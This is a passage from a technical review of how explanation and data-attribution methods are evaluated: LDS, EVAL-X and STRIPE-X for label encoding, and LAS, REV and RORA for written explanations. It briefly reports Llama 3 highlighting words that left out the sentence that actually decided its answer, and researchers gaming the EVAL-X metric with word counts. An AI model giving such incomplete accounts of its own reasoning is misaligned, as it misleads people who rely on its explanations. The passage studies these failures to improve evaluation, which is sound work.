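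The SafeRLHF results also show that simple baselines can score well on LDS. Counting shared words does slightly better than the smaller LoGra, and GTE-Small equals the larger one. One explanation is that models trained on subsets with more unsafe responses assign higher probability to unsafe responses, so a method can predict the outcome fairly well just by identifying unsafe responses. Testing a method that uses only the safety labels would check this directly.

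Results for logistic regression on MNIST suggest that the two kinds of test can rank methods in opposite orders. In the 2021 experiment, the influence function usually failed the class test for this model, while Grad-Cos almost always passed. *dattri*, which includes the same kind of model on the same dataset, rates the main versions of the influence function "much better than random" on LDS for linear models, and Grad-Cos only "better than random". The experiments used different training samples, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the theory. The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example, which is close to what LDS measures.

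In *dattri*, the influence function loses that advantage on neural networks, where its versions do no better than Grad-Cos on LDS. The strongest method is TRAK, which combines an approximation of influence with compressed gradients. DualDA, which has a perfect class score, ranks third on LDS for AwA2, a good result for a method that wasn't designed to predict retraining. A method can therefore have both a high label score and a high LDS, but these results give little reason to substitute one score for the other.

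### Removing or keeping the top-ranked examples

A more direct test removes the examples a method ranks highest, trains a new model, and checks how much the new model differs. Yolcu and colleagues do this for whole datasets. They average the absolute values of each training example's scores over the test images, then remove the examples with the highest averages. The more accuracy falls, the better the method does. They also run the reverse test, training only on the highest-ranked examples, where a smaller loss of accuracy is better.

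Keeping only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that DualDA ranked lowest reduced accuracy to 29%, compared with 45% for the next-best method. On AwA2, LiSSA, a version of the influence function, reduced accuracy to 9%, slightly lower than DualDA's 12%. LiSSA was one of the methods that scored below 0.2 on the class test for that dataset. It may have ranked important training images highly even though they rarely had the predicted label.

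Alternatively, removing images by LiSSA's rankings may have taken more from some classes than from others, which could reduce accuracy even if those images weren't especially informative. Removing random images in the same class proportions would help separate the two explanations.

The label matters even more when the test concerns a single prediction. If a method attributes a photograph's "cat" prediction to 500 training images, all of cats, a model trained without them has seen fewer cats and will probably be less confident that the photograph shows one. Part of that drop would occur after removing any 500 cat images, so a fair test compares it with the drop after removing 500 random cat images.

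Leave-one-out correlation avoids this because it measures how well a method predicts the separate effects of removing individual examples. But it hardly works for neural networks. *dattri* rates all nine of its methods "similar to random" on it. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.022 for its method on a small MNIST network, though the method has an LDS of 0.49 and leads the comparison on both measures. Removing one image from thousands usually changes a network less than retraining it with a different random seed does.

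### Training noise and the cost of retraining

Random seeds affect LDS too, because two models trained on the same subset give different outputs. Vary and colleagues quantify this with a ratio λ, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. If the evaluation averages R seeds per subset, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Even a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would therefore score below 1. The table applies the formula to the median λ for three model-dataset pairs. It uses the ordinary correlation between values, which was close to the rank correlation in their tests. QNLI is a dataset of question-answering sentence pairs, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

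| Model and dataset | λ | Perfect method, 1 seed | Perfect method, 5 seeds | Models trained for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 12,000 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 8,000 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 8,000 |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would get a mediocre score with one seed per subset. Seed noise lowers every method's expected score on a given input by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one method over another. But comparing scores across datasets, or across papers that used different numbers of seeds, can be badly misleading.

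Using few subsets also lowers the score, because the usual estimate of rank correlation is biased. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution and the true score is 0.5, the estimated score with four subsets would average about 0.41. Averaging over thousands of test inputs doesn't remove this bias, because it shifts each input's score in the same direction.

Vary and colleagues correct for both problems. They train two models per subset, estimate the seed noise from the difference between them, and subtract its effect. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer trained models. On CIFAR-10, their correction for the number of subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96.

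Even with these large reductions, the test still needs dozens of trained models, compared with one or two for the label tests. That makes retraining impractical for the largest language models, so researchers who work on them will probably keep using label tests for some time.

### Retraining tests average over many models

LDS compares attribution scores with the average output over many training runs. A user who asks why a model classified a photograph as a cat is asking about the model from one run. If two models trained on the same data classify the photograph as a cat in different ways, a method with the best possible LDS could give the same explanation for both.

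This helps explain why methods can do well without using the model they are meant to explain. Sun and colleagues trained AirRep only on the behaviour of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then used it unchanged for larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters. It predicted the effects of the larger models' training data about as well as the best gradient methods. But its rankings depend only on the texts, so AirRep would fail a model randomization test completely.

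Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that attribution scores can be informative without any training on the target dataset, which fits the same pattern. Such scores are useful for choosing training data for a model that doesn't exist yet, but less useful for investigating a particular model's mistake.

Yolcu and colleagues mention an alternative to training a new model from scratch on altered data. Researchers can fine-tune the finished model on that data and check whether the attribution scores predicted how its outputs changed. This method starts from the model the user asked about, but it measures how that model responds to further training, which may differ from how the original examples shaped it.

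## Can highlighted input features give away the label, and can a metric catch it?

Highlighted features can give away the label, because the choice of what to highlight can carry information that isn't in the features themselves. A metric called EVAL-X catches the most obvious cases, such as a single meaningless pixel whose position stands for a digit, but it misses a method that highlights words typical of the predicted label. A newer score, STRIPE-X, penalises selections that reveal the label through the choice of features. It is hard to estimate for long highlights, and a good score wouldn't show that the highlights describe the model.

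### A code made of selections

Hsia and colleagues give the example of an explanation method that highlights just a single full stop in a movie review if the predicted label is "positive" and a single comma if it is "negative". Neither mark has anything to do with the film, but anyone who knows the code can recover the label every time. A test that measures how well a model can predict the label from the highlighted text would give this method a perfect score if the model can learn the code, even though the highlights convey only the label.

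Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied explanation methods that consist of two networks. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features. A predictor receives only those features, with a mask value replacing the rest, and predicts the label. Joint training rewards accurate predictions and either penalises each selected feature or fixes the number selected. The reasoning is that if a few features are enough for a good prediction, they must be the important ones.

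But the predictor also receives the positions of the selected features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel is more than enough to indicate one of ten digits. The selector can identify the digit from the full image and encode it in the position of the pixel it selects. A jointly trained method called L2X did this. With one pixel per image, often a black one from the background, its predictor was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images.

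Jethani and colleagues proved that training the feature selector and the predictor jointly favours selections that give away the label. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one feature per input, since the choice of feature, or of no feature, can signal the class. When the label is uncertain, different selections can encode different levels of confidence.

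Jethani and colleagues also found a problem that is harder to notice than a black pixel. An explanation can omit what they call control flow features, which matter only because they determine which other features matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal result on a troponin test, which measures heart injury, heart imaging will help predict the risk of death. After a normal result, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A method can highlight the heart image for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever highlighting troponin, because the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. The user then doesn't learn why the highlighted image is relevant.

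### EVAL-X, a judge trained on random masks

EVAL-X scores highlights with a separate model. Jethani and colleagues train this model to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability one half. Because the masks are random, their positions carry no information about the label, so the model learns to predict only from the visible values. The score is the model's accuracy when it is given only the highlighted features of each test input.

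An earlier test called ROAR trains a new model on inputs masked according to the explanations. That model can learn to predict the label from which features are masked, so ROAR can't reliably catch explanations that give the label away.

The table shows the results on MNIST. INVASE is another jointly trained method. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains its predictor on random masks, separately from the selector. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector jointly.

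| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so the pixels L2X selects provide almost no evidence of which digit is shown. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training causes much of the problem.

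The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% accurate with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' highlights on 50 X-rays. REAL-X did best both on EVAL-X and in the radiologists' rankings, where its average rank was 1.08 and the others' ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

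EVAL-X accuracy is much less sensitive to missing control flow features. In one synthetic dataset, a single control flow feature determined which of the other features affected the label. INVASE selected that feature for only 41% of inputs, but its accuracy fell only from 71.3% with its own predictor to 66.8% with EVAL-X. L2X selected it for 24% of inputs, and its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.4%, so a check for a sharp drop would not have flagged either method.

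### Highlights made for one class

A method can also leak the label without joint training. Many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, explain one class at a time, so they give different highlights for "cat" and "dog". Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent and warn that they can leave out evidence against the chosen class, making that class look more likely than it is.

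In one example, a hospital discharge summary notes that the patient "denies chest pain". The probability that the patient will return to hospital is 55% given the full summary, but it appears to be 80% if the highlights leave out "denies".

They prove three results:

- If a class-dependent method uses the true label, its highlights can predict that label better than the full input does.
- If a method's highlights depend only on the input, they can't do better than the full input on average.
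- If a method uses the predicted label, the second result applies, because the model computes that label from the input. But for some inputs, the highlights can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

The discharge summary can illustrate all three. Suppose 100 patients have identical summaries, and 55 of them return to hospital. A judge estimates each patient's probability of return from the highlights. Its score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each patient's outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. Of the numbers used here, only the 55% and 80% come from the original example.

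| Highlights | Probability given to the outcome: 55 who return | Probability given to the outcome: 45 who don't | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary for everyone | 55% | 45% | −0.69 |
| "Denies" left out only for patients who return | 80% | 45% | −0.48 |
| "Denies" left out for everyone | 80% | 20% | −0.85 |

The second row uses the true label to choose the highlights. They score better than the full summary while showing less of it, which is possible only because the choice of words depends on the outcome. The third row uses the predicted label, which is "return" for all 100 patients because 55% is more than half. The average score is worse than the full summary's, but each patient's highlights still suggest an 80% chance of return instead of 55%.

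A distribution-aware method instead selects features that keep the probability of every class close to its value with the full input. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Such a method would tend to keep "denies", because dropping the word moves the estimate from 55% to 80%. Jethani and colleagues introduced two such methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, and also count REAL-X as distribution-aware.

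They compared these three with seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. The evaluation gradually revealed each method's top-ranked features to a judge trained on random masks. On all three datasets, when the class-dependent methods used the true label, the judge scored better with some of the features than with all of them for many of these methods.

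Leakage is the more likely cause of this pattern, although an imperfect judge could also produce it by handling short inputs better than long ones. The second result implies that distribution-aware methods can't score higher than the full input on average, so any excess in their scores has to come from errors in the judge. That excess was small, and the class-dependent methods had a larger one.

The results were mixed when the methods used the predicted label, as a deployed system would have to. Distribution-aware methods did better on average on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs, but slightly worse on the discharge summaries. The best individual scores were often close. On the heart recordings, for example, REAL-X scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069. On the retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL had the best score of all ten methods and REAL-X had the second worst. Jethani and colleagues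 therefore don't recommend either kind of method over the other when the label is a prediction.

They also think class-dependent methods can legitimately be used to explain the same class for every input. For example, a chemist might want to know which parts of molecules make them more likely to stop a bacterium from growing, and have no interest in the evidence for the other class. Because the explained class is always the same, the choice of class can't reveal anything about a particular molecule.

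### How typical words beat EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X with little more than word counts. For each word in the training reviews, they calculated how often it appears under each label. To explain a new prediction, they highlighted the words in the review with the highest ratio of frequency under the predicted label to frequency under the other label. The method uses the model only once, to get the predicted label.

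The model itself was right on 92.5% of the reviews. The table shows EVAL-X's accuracy when it received only the highlighted words.

| Words highlighted | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues suggested that encoding would show up as a sharp decline in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues defined as a drop of ten points. With ten words, the method reaches 82.5% and therefore passes. That score is an average over five versions of the judge, which varied by about five points, so the method may have failed with some of them. With 20 words or more, it passes comfortably.

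A second attack targets the judge, EVAL-X, directly. With access to EVAL-X's weights, a method can search the review for a single word that makes the judge output the predicted label. Without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four stand-in judges and used their majority vote. The real judge's accuracy was then 80% to 84% with up to 50 words and 91.0% with 100.

EVAL-X's use of the typical words was reasonable, because a word like "wonderful" does suggest a positive review. A code of full stops and commas would probably score near chance, so EVAL-X has a low label-only floor. The typical-word method scores far above that floor because it also uses the words in the review, much as the earlier combined baseline added raw-input similarity to the predicted label. But its highlights don't show which words the model relied on. If the model classifies a mixed review as positive, the method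 highlights the praise and leaves out the complaints.

Hsia and colleagues argue that optimising a metric within the rules shouldn't be dismissed as "mere 'gaming'", because benchmarks exist to encourage it. They say a metric works as a benchmark only if serious efforts to raise the score necessarily bring the improvements people want. They give the example of ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision.

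Few metrics would meet the standard set by "necessarily" under every possible attack, but EVAL-X falls well short of it. A table of word frequencies is enough to match the model's own accuracy almost exactly, so a method can game the metric with very little effort.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

The full stop, the missing troponin result and the typical words all seem to involve the same problem, but the 2021 work didn't give a general definition of it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) do so in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They treat an explanation as two pieces of information: which features the method selected and the values of those features.

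Let v be a set of features and x_v their values in input x. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The method is encoding if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability,

y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a,

where y is the label and a is the list of values shown. In other words, take all the inputs that have the highlighted values in the highlighted places. If the label's distribution changes once you also know that the method chose to highlight those places, the selection carries extra information.

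They show that this is equivalent to two conditions holding together:

1. The highlighted values don't settle what the method selects. Some inputs with the same values get a different selection.
2. The label is distributed differently in the inputs that get this selection than in those that don't.

The full-stop code meets both conditions. Many reviews have a full stop in the same place, but the method highlights it only if the prediction is positive, and the reviews where it does so are mostly positive. A method that always highlights the first word fails the first condition, so it isn't encoding. A method that tosses a coin to choose between the first two words meets the first condition but fails the second, because the coin toss is unrelated to the label.

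If a method isn't encoding, the values it highlights contain all the information about the label that the explanation conveys. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get".

One of their examples shows how the definition handles control flow. Three fair coins, a, b and c, each come up 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. If c is 0, the label depends on b in the same way. An explanation method shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

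Suppose the method shows that a is 1. Among all inputs where a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. That probability is 0.9 when the method selected a and 0.5 when it did not. The selection reveals the value of c, so the method is encoding even though the coin it shows is always relevant.

### Which scores detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues distinguish weak from strong detection of encoding. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and strongly detects it if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

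Neither ROAR nor a similar score called FRESH achieves even weak detection. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both scores remove the highlighted features and check how well a model predicts the label from the rest. In the coin example, the remaining coins are c and whichever of a and b doesn't affect the label, and together they carry no information about it. The encoding method therefore gets the best possible score.

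EVAL-X weakly detects encoding if it measures log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the label. An explanation gets the best score only if its highlighted values alone predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of which features to highlight can't add information about the label. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy, the version of the metric that Hsia and colleagues beat. In the simulations that accompany the proof, several encoding explanations had the same EVAL-X accuracy as the best possible explanation.

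EVAL-X doesn't strongly detect encoding, even with log-likelihood. In the coin example, the encoding method scores −0.44, higher than the −0.61 for always showing a, which isn't encoding. The best possible score requires showing two coins, c and the one that matters, and the encoding method is among the best methods limited to one coin.

This is a practical problem because people usually want short highlights. REAL-X, a method designed to avoid encoding, selected the control flow feature every time in the 2021 experiments, which did not fix the number of features it could show. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it behaved like the encoding method on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in an image task.

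### How STRIPE-X works

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER,

where α sets the size of the penalty. ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the highlighted values. It measures how much learning that the method made this selection, or didn't, reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero if the explanation isn't encoding and positive if it is.

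ENCODE-METER is about 0.10 for the coin method. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in all their experiments, which would give the coin method a STRIPE-X score of about −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48. The method that always shows *a* has no penalty, so its score stays at −0.61.

Non-encoding explanations also have a lowest possible score. With two equally common labels it is −0.69, the score a judge would get by giving each label a probability of one half. If the estimates are accurate, any explanation that scores lower must be encoding.

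Estimating the penalty requires a second model in addition to the judge. The second model receives the highlighted values and predicts whether the method would have selected those features, once with the label and once without it. If the label changes the prediction, the selection and the label are linked.

Puli and colleagues tested the scores, where higher is better, on images with four patches. The two on the left were plain colour, and the two on the right were animal photographs. The colour determined which photograph supplied the label "cat" or "dog".

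| Explanation | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that supplies the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A colour patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photograph that supplies the label, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

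STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones, as intended, but this ranking may not be the one a user would want. A method that always shows the bottom photograph, which is the wrong one for about half of the images, ranks above a method that always shows the right photograph but leaves out the colour. Strong detection puts avoiding hidden information ahead of showing relevant information. That makes sense for an audit, but less so for someone who just wants to see the relevant animal.

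The choice of α matters too. The proof shows that some α is large enough for any encoding explanation, but an explanation that encodes only slightly needs a very large one. With α at 20, the last method in the table is only 0.18 below the line. Raising α would widen that margin but also magnify any errors in estimating the penalty, which could make good explanations fail.

The judge can also be wrong. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a badly trained judge always outputs one label when given one noise feature and the other label when given a second noise feature. A method that signals the label by choosing between the two features then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. Hsia and colleagues did something similar when they searched for words that made the judge output the right label.

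### Does the definition catch the typical-word method?

The definition should catch the typical-word method when it highlights a single word. Suppose 100 reviews have the word "terrible" in the same place, and 70 of them are negative. The model classifies 90% of each kind correctly, so it predicts "negative" for 63 of the negative reviews and 3 of the positive ones. Assume the method highlights "terrible" in those 66 reviews and in none of the other 34.

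Both conditions then hold. The method highlights the word in some reviews that contain it but not in others. Of the 66 reviews where it highlights the word, 63 (95%) are negative, compared with 7 of the other 34 (21%). The highlight therefore reveals much more than the word alone, because it also reveals the model's prediction for the whole review.

Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that shows only the one feature that best supports the predicted label. They call this prediction-based encoding and credit it to Hsia and colleagues. They prove that the method is encoding under certain conditions but don't show that real movie reviews meet them. The fourth explanation in the image experiment is of this kind, and its STRIPE-X score was well below the line.

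The effect is less clear for longer highlights. A hundred typical words leave little doubt about the label, so knowing how the words were selected adds less. It could even weaken the evidence, because a hundred positive words are a weaker sign of a positive review if you know they are the most positive words in it. The method might therefore encode the label strongly with one word and only slightly with a hundred. The accuracies that Hsia and colleagues report don't show whether this happens, because accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge is.

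STRIPE-X would be difficult to run on these longer highlights because its second model has to learn when the method makes each selection, and so needs many examples of each one. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten words from a 500-word review, so almost every selection would occur only once. The definition covers the typical-word method, but the published way of estimating the score would need changes before it could be used on that method.

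An explanation method that passes STRIPE-X could still be unfaithful to the model, because STRIPE-X takes only inputs, labels and highlights. Puli and colleagues explain that the labels can come from the data or from a model, depending on which one the user wants to explain. But even with labels from a model, STRIPE-X would give the same highlights the same score for any two models with identical outputs, even if the models compute those outputs differently.

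### Highlights chosen by a language model

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on highlights from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews from a template, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", determined which adjective described the film. They asked Llama 3 for each review's sentiment and the words it based its answer on, including every word it had looked at.

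Llama 3's highlights scored −2.78, far below the line at −0.69. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. It selected only "hollow" for the example above, and only "resplendent" when the second sentence reversed the adjectives. A reader would conclude that the adjective alone determined the answer, though the choice of adjective depended on the second sentence, which Llama 3 didn't select.

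The result doesn't depend much on the size of the penalty. The highlights had an EVAL-X score of −0.497, which is above the threshold on its own. Their ENCODE-METER score was 0.114, so any α above about 1.7 would bring them below the threshold.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how often language models do this in practice. The reviews came from a template built around a control flow sentence, and the analysis covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. The prompt's instruction to give "as few words as possible" also conflicted with its instruction to give every word the model looked at. Llama 3 may have left out the second sentence partly because it was following the first instruction.

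### Newer attempts to prevent leakage

Recent work has looked for ways to prevent leakage during training. In *Hide&amp;Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) start from the 2021 analysis of jointly trained methods and focus on "switch features", which include control flow features. They point out that the mask value can become part of the code that gives away the label.

Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather, and hidden features are replaced with zero. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cold one. The predictor then learns that zero means "warm". If warm and cold days are equally common, temperature looks unimportant on half of the days. Ellinson and colleagues prove that training the selector and predictor jointly can, without losing accuracy, hide a switch feature (one that, like temperature here, determines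 which other features matter) at least as often as its most common range occurs.

The results on synthetic data with a 50% bound came close to this prediction. INVASE identified the switch feature as important on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%. On these datasets, INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features. It would have found at least 99.8% of them if it had always identified the switch feature.

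Their own method, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from the data instead of a fixed mask, so the predictor can't easily tell what is hidden. It identified the switch feature on 100% of inputs in the median run. REAL-X did too, but took 76 seconds to run, compared with five for Hide&Seek. In theory, a predictor could still learn to spot unusual combinations of values, because Hide&Seek draws each feature's replacement separately. In tests with strongly correlated features, Hide&Seek still identified the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time on average.

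Hide&Seek did less well at leaving out irrelevant features. On real credit-card records with synthetic labels, 28% to 39% of the features it selected in the three tasks with a switch didn't affect the label.

A perfect record on switch features also doesn't guarantee that a method avoids encoding as defined in 2024. REAL-X also had a perfect record until Puli and colleagues limited it to a single feature. Random replacement values hide the selection from the predictor, but the user still sees it. With a strong enough penalty on the number of features, Hide&Seek might also drop the switch and reveal it through the features that remain.

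Similar failures occur in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as sets of linked points. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied networks of this kind that produce an explanation along with each prediction. They found that the explanations can have nothing to do with how the network infers the label, even when its predictions are as accurate as possible. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise in ordinary training. Most existing faithfulness metrics can miss them, so Azzolin and colleagues propose a new metric, which reliably detected both the planted and the unplanned explanations in their experiments.

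## How can a test of written explanations tell reasons from a restated answer?

A test can compare an explanation with a bare restatement of the answer and give credit only for what the explanation adds. Researchers published three such corrections between 2020 and 2024, but all three still give some credit to explanations that contain no reasons. In a newer approach, the reader uses the explanation to predict how the model would behave if the input changed, which the answer alone rarely reveals. Written descriptions of a model's activations need a similar control, because the input text can often supply everything they contain.

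### Predicting the answer from the explanation

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to written explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. The observer, or simulator, can be a person or a second language model. It predicts the model's answer from the question alone and again with the explanation. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy.

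Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and a simulator given only the questions correctly predicts 60 of the model's answers. If the simulator is also given the explanation "the answer is B because B is correct", with the letter the model chose each time, it can predict all 100. These explanations raise its accuracy by 40 percentage points, the most possible, without giving a reason for any answer. This is the same problem as the random cat, but in written explanations, and researchers call it label leakage.

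Rejecting every explanation that leaks the answer wouldn't work, because a good argument often makes its conclusion obvious. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

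Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) sorts the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it with the question hidden. The score is the average gain within each group, averaged over the two groups with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking).

The table continues the example with a mixed set of explanations.

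| Group | Explanations | Right from question alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 40 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 13 | 5 points |

The plain gain is 33 points, from 60 to 93 correct. LAS is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points, so the leaking explanations no longer get more weight just because there are more of them.

But they keep their full 40 points within their own group. A method that restated the answer 80 times and wrote something irrelevant the other 20 times would score (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points, nearly as much. The label-only floor for such a mixture is therefore half the distance between the question-only accuracy and 100%, though this arithmetic does not come from the paper. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

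The correction changes which systems look good. Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a small language model, as the simulator. On the commonsense questions, it predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when given that system's explanations, compared with 90.1% for human-written explanations. The system's LAS was −1.3 points, while the human-written explanations scored 14.7. The best system, which writes an explanation for every candidate answer before choosing one, scored 10.3.

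Three authors then took the simulator's role on 600 examples. T5 had classed 214 of the explanations as non-leaking, but 87 of those gave the answer away to the human readers. Part of the gain in the non-leaking group may therefore come from leaks that T5 missed.

They also collected 902 quality ratings from crowdworkers. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone. Good explanations also tend to reveal the answer, so this doesn't prove that restated answers fooled the raters. But it means a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation contains more than the answer.

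### REV and the bare restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a restatement as the baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model learns to predict the answer y from the restatement b, and another learns to predict it from b together with the explanation r. The score is

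REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where g and g′ are the probabilities that the two evaluators give to the answer.

Suppose the restatement alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 60%. An explanation that raises that probability to 90% scores ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. One that repeats the restatement leaves it at 60% and scores 0. One that points to a different answer and lowers it to 30% scores −0.69.

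Crowdworkers judged explanations from four sources on 230 commonsense questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, but LAS ranked the source they rated lowest above another source.

The baseline has a weakness because the evaluators never see the question. A reader who sees only the sentence about mushrooms can't be sure whether the answer is "refrigerator" or "mushrooms", and repeating the question would settle it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a REV score of 0.436 for an explanation that just restated the question. The best score for human-written explanations in its main experiments was 0.284.

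True-or-false questions have the opposite problem. The restatement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals that the answer is "True", so a real explanation can add almost nothing.

REV also doesn't measure whether an explanation is factual, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They scored the reasoning of two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's average REV score was slightly higher, at 0.99 against 0.92. An explanation that uses invented facts can score as high as one that uses true facts, though supporting a wrong answer isn't a fault in itself.

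### RORA and the retrained judge

RORA tries to make the judge ignore leaks instead of subtracting them afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. Such a model is likelier to pick up a shortcut like "the answer is True" than to follow an argument.
2. Have a language model rewrite those words once for each possible answer. The label stays the same, so a question whose answer is "True" now appears with explanations that point to "True" and to "False".
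3. Train the judge on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a single prediction rule that works equally well on each of them. The rewritten words no longer predict the label, so the judge has to rely on the rest.
4. Compare this judge with a baseline model that sees only the question x:

RORA = log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x).

Suppose each judge gives the right answer a probability of 50% after seeing only the question. Adding "The answer is True" might raise an ordinary judge's probability to 98%, for a score of log(0.98/0.5) = 0.67. The same sentence raises the retrained judge's probability only to 52%, for a score of 0.04. Relevant facts raise the retrained judge's probability to 56%, for a score of 0.11.

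These invented probabilities are close to the average scores that Jiang and colleagues report for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. For the Chuck Norris question, the human-written facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The scores in the uncorrected column come from an ordinary judge.

| Explanation | Uncorrected | LAS | REV | RORA |
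|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA is the only test that gives the facts about the same score with and without the answer attached, and scores both versions well above the two restatements. LAS scores a restatement more than five times as high as the facts.

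The correction is incomplete on multiple-choice questions. On ECQA, another commonsense dataset, the restated question and answer still scored 0.325, a quarter of the 1.30 for human-written explanations. RORA's correlation with human judgements of individual explanations was a modest 0.36, but REV's was only 0.05.

RORA checks for leaks word by word. A writer could also give away the answer by choosing which true facts to mention, much as a highlighter can encode a label in its selections, and RORA isn't designed to detect this. It also doesn't check facts. Setting the penalty very high pulls every score towards zero, including those of good explanations.

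Another limit of REV and RORA is that they need only questions, answers and explanations, so an argument by someone who has never seen the model can score as well as a true account of the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) instead measures which of the model's activations affect the answer and which affect the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are. But an explanation that repeats the answer may well depend on the same activations as the answer, so this score also needs a restatement control.

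### Predicting what would change the answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced counterfactual simulatability, a test in which the reader uses an explanation to predict how the model would behave on related inputs. "The answer is B because B is correct" is nearly useless for this, because it gives no clue about which edits to the question would change the answer.

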